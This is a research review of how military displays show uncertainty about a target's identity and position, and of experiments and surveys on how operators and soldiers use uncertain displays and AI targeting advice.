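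The standard lets operators turn off the frames on land equipment symbols, which hides some of the uncertainty about identity. Color is then the only sign of identity unless there is text. According to the U.S. Army's *Military Symbols*, a field manual based on the current edition of the standard, friends and assumed friends have the same color, so an unframed blue tank could be either. In the 2014 edition, an unframed red tank could be suspect or hostile.

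### What one symbol hides

Suppose the software gives an aircraft a 60% chance of being hostile, 30% of being neutral and 10% of being friendly. If the system always shows the most likely identity, the aircraft gets the hostile frame. Even if the percentages are perfectly calibrated, that frame will be wrong for 40 out of every 100 such aircraft, and 10 of the 40 will be friendly.

A more cautious rule might reserve "hostile" for chances of 90% or more and use "suspect" from 50% to 90%. The aircraft would then get the dotted frame, along with many others that pose different risks:

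| Aircraft | Hostile | Neutral | Friendly | Hostile, if it doesn't answer a friend-or-foe query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 67% |
| B | 60% | 5% | 35% | 92% |
| C | 85% | 14% | 1% | 86% |

The last column assumes that every friendly aircraft answers the query and no other aircraft does. Silence then rules out "friendly", and the chances of the other two identities grow in proportion. For aircraft A, the chance of "hostile" becomes 60 ÷ (60 + 30), or 67%. For aircraft B, it becomes 60 ÷ (60 + 5), or 92%, which is enough to change its symbol.

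The dotted frame therefore does not show which check would be most useful. A friend-or-foe query could resolve most of the doubt about aircraft B, but the crew would learn more about aircraft A from a flight plan or a civilian transponder.

The frame also doesn't show how much harm a mistake would do. If aircraft A has a 30% chance of being an airliner with 150 people on board and is otherwise a bomber, firing at it would kill an average of 45 neutral people. If the neutral possibility were a cargo plane with a crew of four, the percentages and the frame would be the same, but the average would be about one.

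The icon inside the frame could show that the aircraft looks like an airliner, but the fill color could not once the track is marked suspect. The 2014 edition of the standard lets designers fill civilian symbols with purple, except when the track is suspect or hostile, in which case the fill stays red. The standard does have a code word, "zombie", for a suspect aircraft that follows air traffic rules or a recognized traffic pattern.

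Showing all three percentages would reveal these differences, but the percentages depend on local base rates, which may be unknown. In that case "60%" would be falsely precise, and the vaguer word "suspect" would describe the evidence better.

### How software draws an uncertain position

Uncertainty about position is easier to put into numbers than uncertainty about identity, because engineers can measure how far off a sensor usually is. Suppose a radar 50 kilometers southeast of a ship measures distance with a typical error (standard deviation) of 50 meters and direction with a typical error of 0.115 degrees. At that range, the direction error is about 100 meters sideways. The ship's position is therefore twice as uncertain along the northeast–southwest line as along the line to the radar.

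Tracking software stores this uncertainty in a covariance matrix. With errors measured east and north, in square meters, it looks like this:

| | East | North |
|---|---|---|
| East | 6,250 | 3,750 |
| North | 3,750 | 6,250 |

The two 6,250s are variances, so the typical error is √6,250, or 79 meters, along both the east-west and north-south axes. The 3,750 is the covariance, which is positive because a ship that is further east than the estimate is probably also further north.

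To get an ellipse from the matrix, turn the axes until the covariance disappears. Here that takes 45 degrees, because the two variances are equal. Call the error toward the northeast u and the error toward the northwest v:

u = (east + north) ÷ √2

v = (north − east) ÷ √2

variance of u = (6,250 + 6,250 + 2 × 3,750) ÷ 2 = 10,000

variance of v = (6,250 + 6,250 − 2 × 3,750) ÷ 2 = 2,500

covariance of u and v = (6,250 − 6,250) ÷ 2 = 0

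The typical errors are the square roots, 100 and 50 meters, which match the radar's errors. If the errors follow bell curves, all points on the following ellipse are equally likely, and a larger k gives a larger ellipse:

(u ÷ 100)² + (v ÷ 50)² = k²

Dividing u by 100 and v by 50 turns the ellipse into a circle of radius k. The probability density at a distance r from the center is proportional to e^(−r²/2), and a thin ring at that distance has a length proportional to r. Adding up the rings from 0 to k gives the chance that the ship is inside:

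probability = 1 − e^(−k²/2)

| k | Half-length and half-width | Chance that the ship is inside | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 m and 50 m | 39% | 1.6 hectares |
| 1.18 | 118 m and 59 m | 50% | 2.2 hectares |
| 2 | 200 m and 100 m | 86% | 6.3 hectares |
| 2.45 | 245 m and 122 m | 95% | 9.4 hectares |

The smallest ellipse contains the ship 39% of the time. People may expect 68%, because that share of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation, but that figure applies to errors along a single line rather than in two dimensions.

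The 2014 edition describes its ellipse as the area where the object is most likely to be, but its drawing instructions don't specify a probability. One manufacturer could draw the 39% ellipse and another the 95% ellipse, which has six times the area, and an operator couldn't tell which was which. A small label such as "95%" would fix this.

A second radar can shrink the ellipse. If an equally good one stands 50 kilometers southwest of the ship, its errors are largest in the direction where the first radar's are smallest. If the two radars' errors are independent, the software adds the reciprocals of their variances along each axis. Here 1/10,000 + 1/2,500 = 1/2,000, so the typical error falls to √2,000, or about 45 meters, in every direction. But the calculation is valid only if both radars detected the same ship. If they detected different ships, the software will draw a small ellipse around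 a place where there may be no ship.

### Old reports and quality numbers

Uncertainty grows between reports. Suppose the software's estimate of the ship's velocity has a typical error of 5 meters per second in each direction. After a minute without a report, this contributes a typical position error of 300 meters in each direction, raising the total along the two axes from 100 and 50 meters to 316 and 304. If the software moved the original 95% ellipse with the symbol but didn't enlarge it, the ellipse would contain the ship only about 14% of the time.

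Systems often keep a symbol moving by dead reckoning, which assumes that the object has kept its last reported course and speed. The Department of Defense treats the calculated position as "present", so a hostile ship keeps its solid frame even though no sensor has detected it there. A dotted line back to the last reported position can show how far the symbol has moved by dead reckoning.

Another option is a circle around the last reported position that shows the furthest the object could have gone. For a ship with a top speed of 30 knots, the circle has a radius of 10 nautical miles after 20 minutes. The ship is almost certainly inside the circle, but unlike an error ellipse, the circle doesn't show where in that large area the ship is likely to be.

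A track quality number is a single grade for a track's accuracy. On Link 16, a data link that NATO forces use, it runs from 0 to 15, and higher is better. A single number can't show the direction in which the position is most uncertain. A grade based on area would be the same for the 100-by-50-meter ellipse and a circle with a radius of 71 meters, but a search team would want to know which way the ellipse points. The number also covers only position, not identity, so an airliner's track may have the highest grade.

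A mark for a stale track shows only that the last report is older than some limit. A parked truck may still be where a patrol saw it an hour ago, while a jet at 250 meters per second covers 15 kilometers in a minute. A sensible limit would therefore depend on how fast the object can move.

Summers, Jones and Flo (2005), in *Increasing Situational Awareness by Visualizing Uncertainty*, propose attaching a time and a confidence value to each symbol. If a later report shows no enemy where an earlier one did, the operator could move the symbol to a "lost contact" list, which takes it off the map but keeps a record of it. They also suggest shading areas that no sensor has covered, since a blank area may mean either that no enemy is there or that nobody has looked. Two of the three worked for the company that sells the software, and the paper reports no tests with users.

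### Whether people find the right symbol

This detail helps only if the operator notices the symbol. *Detection of Common Warfighting Symbology (MIL-STD-2525) Air Symbols* (Fletcher, Arnold and Cockshell, 2011) reports a test of how well people find symbols, using 23 employees of Australia's defense research organization. Each participant did 800 trials, looking for one kind of aircraft symbol among 10 or 40 symbols on a black screen. The target was present in half the trials. In half the trials, the symbols overlapped in pairs.

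Researchers tested two older versions of the American symbols. The B version marked assumed friends and suspects with a small question mark beside the frame. The C version replaced the question mark with a dashed outline in white and the color assigned to the identity.

With the B version, each extra symbol on the screen added about 12 milliseconds to the search for an unknown or neutral aircraft, and about 25 milliseconds on average for the other four identities. With 40 symbols, the difference is only half a second. A more worrying result is that when symbols overlapped, participants missed about 15% of the friends, assumed friends, suspects and hostiles, or roughly 70 misses in 460 trials for each identity.

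Question marks also made doubtful tracks easier to find than certain ones. Participants found suspects more efficiently than hostiles, probably because a question mark is easier to notice than its absence. The dashed outline reversed this order for red symbols. The extra time per symbol fell to about 15 milliseconds for suspects and 10 for hostiles, and participants missed fewer hostiles.

The same change made participants slower to find friendly aircraft, both friends and assumed friends, and they missed more of them. They complained that the white dashes didn't stand out from the light blue. The 2014 edition uses black and white dots instead, which should have more contrast, but the experiment came too early to test them.

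Operators at work might miss more than trial participants do, because real displays have maps, radar returns and labels behind and around the symbols. Hostile aircraft are also rare in most places, and people miss rare targets more often. But a trained crew that watches a track for ten minutes has many more chances to notice it than a participant in a single trial.

*Evaluation of symbol sets for naval tactical displays* (McFadden, Jeon and colleagues, 2008) reports four experiments for the Canadian navy comparing the B version with the simpler shapes already used on Canadian frigates. Without color, people could tell the older shapes apart more easily, but with color there was no significant difference between the two sets, so color seems to make up for weaknesses in the shapes. Icons inside the frames had little effect on how well people found the frames, and the Australian test likewise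 found only a moderate slowdown and no extra errors.

Neutral symbols were among the easiest to find in the Australian test, but McFadden and colleagues call them unsuitable for electronic displays at the recommended size. This apparent disagreement probably arises because the Australian test used only aircraft. A green symbol stands out among red, blue and yellow ones, but the neutral symbols for an aircraft, a ship and a submarine are all green and differ only in small details of the frame.

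Adding signs of uncertainty to a symbol leaves operators less attention for the other information it shows. In *Visualization of Uncertainty*, a US Air Force briefing, Aleva and Schaffner (2005) note that the standard symbols can show up to ten kinds of information but "do very little to address uncertainty". In a pilot study they report, people took in less once a symbol showed more than four or five kinds. A symbol that shows identity, type, speed and direction already has four. The briefing gives no details of the participants, so the limit is only a rough guide.

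### Fading and blurring

Some designers would show doubt by making a symbol fainter or blurrier instead of adding marks to it. Others worry that operators will overlook a faint symbol, which may mark the most dangerous object on the map.

People seem to understand fading and blurring as signs of doubt. Finger and Bisantz (2002) found that people could correctly rank increasingly degraded icons by certainty. When classifying contacts as friendly or hostile, people who saw only degraded icons did at least as well as those who also saw probabilities. MacEachren and colleagues (2012) tested which visual features people associate with uncertainty. Blur was among the most intuitive, transparency was acceptable, and weaker color, which designers had often recommended, did poorly. In the rifle experiments, a patch that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell worked better than a pie chart.

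*Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian military, suggests combining transparency, blur and degraded icons when a report is doubtful in several ways. It also reports that still images of uncertainty have generally led to better decisions than animated ones. But it warns that few studies have evaluated such displays systematically, and that the displays people prefer aren't always the ones that help them most.

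The evidence that people overlook faded symbols is less direct. Fading reduces a symbol's contrast with its surroundings, which could make it harder to find. Participants in the Australian test blamed low contrast for their trouble with the white and light blue outlines, but Fletcher and colleagues note that dash length, frame shape or the monitor may also have contributed. Summers and colleagues plan a filter that would show only reports from sources with a reliability of, say, 70% or more. This is an extreme form of fading, because a correct warning from a source rated 65% would be hidden completely.

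The experiments on each side measured different things. Ranking icons by certainty shows that people understand the icons once they look at them, while a search task shows whether people look at them at all. Repeating Fletcher and colleagues' task with hostile symbols at several levels of fading, on a realistic map, could settle much of the dispute. Even then, an operator who notices a symbol and understands that it is uncertain may not act on that uncertainty.

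The danger also depends on what the fading represents. If it shows doubt about the most likely label, and an object is either a missile or a bird, the faintest symbol will be the one with a 50% chance of being a missile. Fading could instead show the chance that an object is a missile, so that the faintest symbols are almost certainly birds, which an operator can safely overlook. Bisantz and colleagues used transparent icons in a missile-defense game in 2011, and a designer who borrows the idea has to choose between these two meanings.

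A display could keep the frame of every possible threat at full brightness and fade only the color inside it to show doubt about identity. The operator would notice the object as easily as before and see the doubt on looking closer. Doubt about position could stay in the ellipse outside the frame, since an operator might take a blurred symbol to mean that the object's location is uncertain.

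## Decisions by air-defence, naval and command operators shown uncertainty

When air-defense operators can see how uncertain their data are, they may classify more aircraft as threats without getting better at telling which ones are. The main evidence is an experiment by Maria Riveiro and colleagues, *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014). Twenty-two experienced air traffic operators had only a few minutes to identify and prioritize objects (119, according to Chung and Wark) in a simulated air-defense scenario.

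One group of operators saw three signs of uncertainty, and the other group saw none of them. Line thickness showed the accuracy of sensor values such as an object's altitude or range. A see-through circle covered the area where the object might be, and a number from 0 to 1 rated the quality of the track.

| Measure | Group shown uncertainty, compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Attempts needed for a final identification | Fewer |
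| Identities assigned | More "hostile" and "suspect" |
| Priorities assigned | Higher |
| Threats found, threats missed, false alarms | No significant difference |
| Decision time and reported workload | No increase |
| Stated confidence | No significant difference |

Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts assume the worst when the data are uncertain and safety is at stake. Suppose a made-up rule treats aircraft below 1,000 meters as suspicious, and the display puts one at 1,500 meters. An operator who sees only that figure will probably let it pass. If the display also shows a typical error of 500 meters, the aircraft has about a 16% chance of being below the limit. An operator who plans for the worst will then mark it as suspect. Doing so minimizes expected harm if missing a threat is more than about five times as bad as a needless "suspect" label.

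An unnecessary label does little harm if it only leads to a closer look at the aircraft. But other crews may receive the label without the thick line that led to it, and they could think the judgment was firmer than it was.

Accuracy did not measurably improve, so needing fewer attempts could be an improvement or could mean that operators settled on "hostile" sooner and reconsidered less. Each extra threat label was either right or wrong, so if the scoring counted all of them, hits or false alarms also rose, but by less than the experiment could detect.

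### What a null result from 22 operators means

The lack of a significant effect on accuracy is only weak evidence that there was none. If the 22 operators were split evenly, a standard comparison of the groups had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large, but only about a 20% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation.

Even if both groups had scored the same on average, the 95% interval for the true difference would run from about −0.9 to +0.9 standard deviations. If operators typically differ by 10 percentage points in the share of threats they find, the display could be raising or lowering that share by up to 9 points. The results for time and workload are similarly imprecise, so it is too early to say that showing uncertainty doesn't slow operators down or add to their workload.

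An experiment that gave two groups different displays would need about 64 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and few armed forces could spare 128 experts for a display test. Letting every operator use both displays would take far fewer operators, because differences in skill would largely cancel out. If operators' scores on the two displays correlated at 0.8, about 15 operators would be enough.

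### What experience changes

Novice and expert air traffic operators classified threatening targets on a display that showed uncertainty visually. The experts were significantly more confident than the novices, but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or time, although the experts took longer on average. The experts also opened the detailed information about each object more often. None of the novices reported that the signs of uncertainty made them more confident.

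The experts' extra checking could mean that they understood the situation better. If so, their decisions should eventually improve, and a larger experiment might detect the improvement. Until one does, a commander has little reason to treat an operator's confidence as evidence that an identification is right.

Experience seems to matter more for whether people act or wait. *Tactical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (St. John, Callan and colleagues, 2000), as summarized by Chung and Wark, reports two experiments for the US Navy. In one, uncertainty about the enemy's strength and position made inexperienced participants more likely to wait, while experienced ones decided as quickly as before. In the other, marines saw a map that marked the enemy's expected movements, either with arrows or with blobs around the area where the enemy might be in six hours. They recalled the enemy's expected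 direction and distance better than marines who had to infer them.

Kobus and colleagues similarly found in 2001 that, among 52 marines in a simulated command post, the experienced ones acted sooner and chose better courses of action when the situation was unclear. The uncertainty came from missing reconnaissance reports, and no display drew attention to it. But if inexperienced people hesitate when they know the situation is unclear, a display that makes this obvious could slow them down. Riveiro and colleagues' finding that the display took no extra time came from experienced operators and may not apply to new ones.

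### Showing the reasons as well

Threat evaluation software estimates whether a target has the intent, capability and opportunity to attack. For *Transparency of Military Threat Evaluation through Visualizing Uncertainty and System Rationale*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) interviewed operators about displaying the software's uncertainty together with its reasons. Interviews can show what operators think they need, but not whether it would improve their decisions.

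Operators may decide more accurately if they can see the reasons for a machine's confidence, since students in a study by Tatasciore and colleagues became more accurate when they could see how the aid had scored each option. If a display shows "threat, 0.8" and adds that the aircraft is descending and has left its airway, the operator can check those reasons against the flight plan.

Operators need time to read a system's reasons, however. Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, concludes from tests in several fields that this kind of transparency can improve operators' performance and help them match their trust to the system's reliability. It also warns that workload may rise and decisions may take longer. A crew with several minutes to identify an aircraft could probably accept the delay, but a crew with 20 seconds could not.

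### Locating a contact by sound

Submarine crews mostly find other vessels by listening, which gives them the direction of a sound but not its distance. To a submarine lying still, a ship 5 kilometers away moving at 5 meters per second can produce the same sequence of directions as one 10 kilometers away on a parallel course at 10 meters per second. The submarine has to move to tell the two ships apart. If it shifts one kilometer to the side, the direction changes by about 11 degrees for the nearer ship and 6 degrees for the farther one. Noise in the water makes these differences harder to measure, so the officer in charge has to decide when the distance estimate is good enough to act on.

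Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994), in *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making*, gave 16 experienced submarine officers simulated problems that showed uncertainty either in words or as an ellipse. The ellipse led to better range estimates only when the ocean was noisy and the software had modeled the conditions correctly. That makes sense, because in quiet water there is little uncertainty to show, and a wrong model would produce a misleading ellipse. The officers' confidence did not reliably differ between the two formats.

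Chung and Wark conclude nearly the opposite, that showing uncertainty helps with easy tasks but not with hard ones. They base this on an experiment in which people used maps of wetlands to choose sites for a conservation area (easy) and an airport (hard). Showing uncertainty on the map improved only the easy choice. The two findings are compatible if the benefit depends on how much the uncertainty affects the decision. In noisy water, uncertainty about range is the main problem, while someone siting an airport has many other things to consider.

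Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2013), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, tested 15 officers who taught at the US Navy's submarine school. The seven experts taught skills needed for the task, such as tactics, and the other eight officers taught subjects such as navigation. Each officer worked through one scenario with a table of the target's possible courses, speeds and ranges, and another with the possibilities drawn on maps and plots. The officer steered the submarine and announced when the estimate was good enough to fire a torpedo. The researchers then calculated whether the torpedo would have hit.

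The officers would have hit the target 80% of the time with the drawings and 62% of the time with the table. The experts hit 84% of the time, and the type of display made no difference to them. The other officers hit 75% of the time with the drawings and 54% of the time overall, which implies that they hit about a third of the time with the table.

The paper reports these differences as statistically significant, but its figures are hard to reconcile. Fifteen officers with two attempts each would make 30 attempts, yet the paper reports 27 hits and 10 misses, a total of 37. An ordinary test of 80% against 62%, with 15 attempts on each display, gives a p-value of about 0.28. For the non-experts alone, with eight attempts on each display, the p-value is about 0.09. Officers took an average of 582 seconds with the drawings and 695 with the table. The paper reports that the drawings made decisions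 faster, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The benefit may not come from the format alone, because the drawings also contained more information than the table. One plot graded every possible solution, while the table listed only the most likely ones. The experiment can't show what happens when operators get no indication of uncertainty, because submariners had used displays of uncertainty for 25 years and the researchers considered it impossible to remove them.

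Kirschenbaum and colleagues attribute the result to how well the format fits the problem. Location is spatial, so an officer with a table has to turn the numbers into a mental picture. The officers thought aloud as they worked, and 31% of their remarks involved their own calculations or projections when they had the table, compared with 27% when they had the drawings. Experts have practiced this conversion for years, which may be why the table did not hurt their performance.

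The same idea could explain an exception to the general finding that static displays work better than moving ones. In a 1998 experiment by Mahan and colleagues, people estimated when a ship would arrive at a pier. Under the hardest conditions, an animated display of uncertainty improved their estimates, while spatial and numerical displays did not. Movement suited the task because arrival is a matter of time. The idea gives designers less help with showing uncertainty about identity, because whether a contact is hostile isn't a question about place or time, and no format obviously matches it.

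### Whether a number spoils a good symbol

Chung and Wark report that people identified targets less well when a symbol that already showed uncertainty also had the confidence level written beside it. They suggest information overload as a possible reason. A designer might conclude that confidence figures should be left off the map.

The claim goes back to *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (Finger and Bisantz, 2002), but the original result is weaker than the claim. The experiment compared degraded icons alone, degraded icons with a numerical probability, and ordinary icons with a probability. People who saw only the degraded icons did better on some measures and equally well on others, so the number never helped.

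Bisantz's later experiments found that adding numbers neither helped nor hurt much. *Displaying Uncertainty* (Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch, 2005) tested people buying simulated stocks, with uncertainty shown by blurred and colored icons, phrases, numbers or combinations of these. The format made little difference, but people did better when the scale had finer steps. *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task* (Bisantz, Cao and colleagues, 2011) used the missile-defense game with transparent icons. Numbers beside the icons again had little effect, and players did best when they could switch between different ways of drawing the icons. Bartlett and McCarley also found that five formats produced similar results in their colored-dot task. On this evidence, a designer can decide whether to print the number based on other considerations, such as clutter.

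In the missile-defense game, players who could see probabilities, as numbers or as transparency, also fired when objects were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles than players who could not. Similarly, Riveiro and colleagues' experiment produced extra "hostile" labels, and the soldiers with a threat bar in their headsets seemed less cautious.

Firing early can be sensible when missing a threat is by far the worse mistake, but the harmless objects in the game included planes as well as birds. A real crew that fires at lower probabilities will sometimes shoot down a harmless plane and kill the people on board, so when introducing such a display, a commander should probably also set a minimum probability for firing.

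Chung and Wark also describe a 2005 experiment by Omodei and colleagues in which people given more detailed information made worse decisions but thought they had done better. Under time pressure, they may have spent their effort collecting information instead of concentrating on what was important.

### Text labels on a commander's map

Commanders see the output of target recognition software as one part of a shared map. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* used such a map, the US military's Tactical Awareness Kit, to compare text labels with hover-over dots as ways of showing how likely each of the software's identifications was to be correct. A simulated ground operation played out on the map and paused at decision points so that the researchers could measure how well users understood the situation.

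In an experiment by Adam Rocca and eight colleagues at the US Military Academy, users understood the situation best with the text labels. West Point's *2025 GEN Donald R. Keith Memorial Capstone Conference* (2025) lists their paper as the third best at a conference for undergraduate engineering projects. They acknowledge that their sample of users was small, so the ranking of the designs is tentative.

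The labels may have worked better mainly because their probabilities were always visible, rather than because they used words. Users had to move the pointer to a dot to see its probability. Dots with their probabilities always printed beside them might have worked just as well. On a crowded map, though, permanent labels would cover one another, and showing probabilities only on hover might work better.

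Rocca and colleagues conclude that good displays of uncertainty lead to sounder decisions, but measuring people's understanding can't show this. People can know that the software gives a truck a 60% chance of being hostile and still not know whether 60% is enough to act on.

### Counter-drone and command-center trials

Identification is especially hard for counter-drone crews because a small drone can look like a bird on radar and the crew may have only a few tens of seconds to respond. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) draws lessons from European trials of several manufacturers' systems. Operators found ellipses and simple confidence badges on the main display easier to interpret than numbers hidden elsewhere. They also judged better how far to trust the software when it gave a short reason for changing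 its classification, such as which sensor had caused the change.

These lessons fit the earlier evidence on reasons and on hidden figures, but they come from observing whole systems. The paper reports no controlled comparison and does not give the number of operators, and systems from different manufacturers differ in much more than how they show uncertainty. As in the West Point experiment, it is also unclear whether the badges worked because they were simple or because they were always visible.

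Doroftei and colleagues also recommend alerts that combine severity with confidence, so that alerts with low severity or low confidence stay unobtrusive. The method of combining them matters. If an object heading for a crowded airport terminal has a 20% chance of being a drone with explosives, confidence is low but the expected harm is very large. A rule that multiplies severity by confidence would make that alert prominent, while one that requires both to be high would keep it unobtrusive.

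Other recent command-center studies have tested ways to direct operators' attention without showing them uncertainty. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), mission commanders supervised simulated drones while an eye tracker followed their gaze and software added visual cues. Performance improved, although 88% of participants did not notice the cues. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026) found a further improvement when sounds accompanied the visual cues. Its participants had military training but were not mission commanders.

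If people follow a cue without noticing it, they can't discount it when the software is wrong. But researchers studying uncertainty could use the eye tracker to record whether operators look at a track's error circle or confidence badge before they call the track hostile. This would help distinguish operators who never saw the uncertainty from those who saw it and went ahead anyway.

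## Survey experiments with military personnel on AI targeting advice

A survey can reach hundreds or thousands of soldiers, far more than a display test can. In a survey experiment on targeting, respondents judge cases presented in text or pictures and receive advice on each one. The researchers randomly vary who gives the advice, how good it is said to be and sometimes whether it is right. Some designs ask for an answer before the advice appears and let respondents change it afterwards, so researchers can see directly whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

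The main advantage of survey experiments is their larger sample size. With 1,000 people split evenly between two versions of a survey, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. Riveiro and colleagues' study of 22 air-defense operators could reliably detect only a difference seven times as large. The main disadvantage is that surveys are less realistic, because respondents don't work long shifts or face an enemy, and their mistakes don't kill anyone.

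### Well tested or still in testing

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had been to university.

Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they judged ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds each. The first five were easier, and some of the later ones hid one feature completely. After their first answer, respondents usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could keep or change their answer.

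Each recommendation came with a sentence about the adviser, which either had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or was "still undergoing testing". Kahn and colleagues call these the high-confidence and low-confidence versions, but neither was a confidence score. The sentence described the adviser's history and did not depend on how clearly the aircraft was visible.

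| Adviser | Cadets who changed their answer | Public who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for a less-tested one, while members of the public hardly distinguished between them. Neither group reliably treated AI advisers differently from human ones.

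These rates come from the paper's text, which gives overall rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public. Its summary tables give 14% and 23%, about twice as high, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so how often either group changed its answers is uncertain. If all the rates in the text are too low by the same factor, the cadets still responded to the testing history and the public still didn't.

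Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as better calibrated, but the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. It was therefore right about half the time under either description of its testing, and a cadet who ignored the testing history would have done just as well. The cadets still responded in a sensible direction, since a well-tested adviser usually deserves more weight.

The sentence was also a vague cue, because it said that testing had taken place but didn't give the result. Software can do badly in extensive testing. An operator would learn much more from "Right in 90% of tests, none of them in snow".

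### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice

Kahn and colleagues measured misuse and disuse using the easier pictures that came with AI advice, where respondents could check every feature for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
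| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The percentages in the second and third rows seem to be shares of all the easier judgments with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in 8.3% of judgments and the public in 18.2%, according to estimates from a statistical model. The 95% intervals, 4% to 12% for cadets and 15% to 21% for the public, don't overlap.

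The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably far too high. Kahn and colleagues counted everyone who received correct advice and didn't change their answer, and the totals suggest that this included people who had already answered correctly. The advice should have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 judgments. If cadets were right 77% of the time at first, as they were during practice, they already agreed with the advice in about 199 of those cases. That would leave about 30 rejections instead of 229, or 6% of all judgments instead of 44%.

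This estimate is rough, because the cadets may have done better or worse under time pressure than in practice. But it undermines the paper's conclusion that people were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, because the cadets may have made the two mistakes about equally often.

The difference between cadets and the public in accepting wrong advice is better supported, but the reason for it is unclear. The public got 52% of the practice pictures right, when guessing would get 50%. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer, so the public may have followed the AI because they couldn't tell the aircraft apart.

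The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but each score came from only five pictures. About three-quarters of the variation in the public's scores was luck, judging by their spread, so the adjustment can remove only part of the difference in skill.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more discerning, though they say they can't prove it. Their model gives little support for an effect of exposure to AI. The cadets knew more about AI and had used it more than the public, but neither this background nor respondents' attitudes toward AI predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets' trust in AI was also almost the same as the public's (0.61 versus 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1).

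The samples also differed in other ways. The cadets were at an American academy and earned a small course credit for taking part, while the public came from nine countries and answered three years earlier. A fairer comparison would use American students surveyed in the same year as the cadets and equally good at telling the aircraft apart.

### Approving a strike

A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), asked soldiers about strikes in two experiments. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published it in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting aid.

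*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, describes the plan for a study in which respondents would assess intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether soldiers would defer more to the AI because it seemed objective, or less because of its limits and because of doubts about who would be responsible for its mistakes.

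*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

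The larger gap in cases with high civilian harm doesn't necessarily mean that soldiers trusted the AI less in those cases. The more harm a mistake would do, the more confident an officer must be to approve a strike, so a small difference in trust may change the decision only when the stakes are high. Suppose an officer thinks a human analyst's identification is 90% likely to be right and the AI's is 85% likely. If a mistaken strike is as bad as a missed target, the threshold for approval is 50% and the officer approves both strikes. If a mistaken strike is seven times as bad, the threshold is 87.5% and the officer approves only the strike the analyst recommended.

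"Aversion" here is measured relative to human advice. In an invented example, soldiers approve 80% of the strikes that analysts recommend and 70% of those that the AI recommends, when only half of each deserve approval. The soldiers are averse to the AI by this measure but still approve too many of its strikes.

More information about the target reduced the gap. The abstract attributes the reduction to "explainable AI" features, and Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap. A commenter on Schneier's post says that the second experiment's scenarios included three points of source data. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions a confidence score, so the study supports showing the basis of a recommendation but provides little evidence about showing a number.

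If only the second experiment included the source data, the evidence for the improvement comes from comparing two separate experiments, which is weaker than randomly assigning people to see the data or not. Closing the gap is also not a benefit in itself, because a display that only made the AI look as authoritative as an analyst would close it too. However, the abstract reports that participants evaluated the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully, which is more encouraging than higher approval would be.

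### Labels that made no difference

Military personnel have also disregarded software in a task closer to shooting. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers for the Australian Army in 2024. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger took out a weapon, a phone or a camera, and the trainee could shoot with a mouse click. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

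Some clips had mock AI labels on the objects. These are the shares of correct decisions:

| Label | Clear video (54 trainees) | Blurred video (27 trainees) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 69% |
| None | 78% | 67% |
| Incorrect | 76% | 72% |

The labels had no statistically significant effect in either version. (The paper assigns these percentages to only one of its two scenes, but they match the overall results for both.) The experiment could still have missed a moderate effect, because the margin of error for a difference between two rows is about 8 percentage points for the clear clips, with about 216 clips per kind of label, and about 12 points for the blurred clips.

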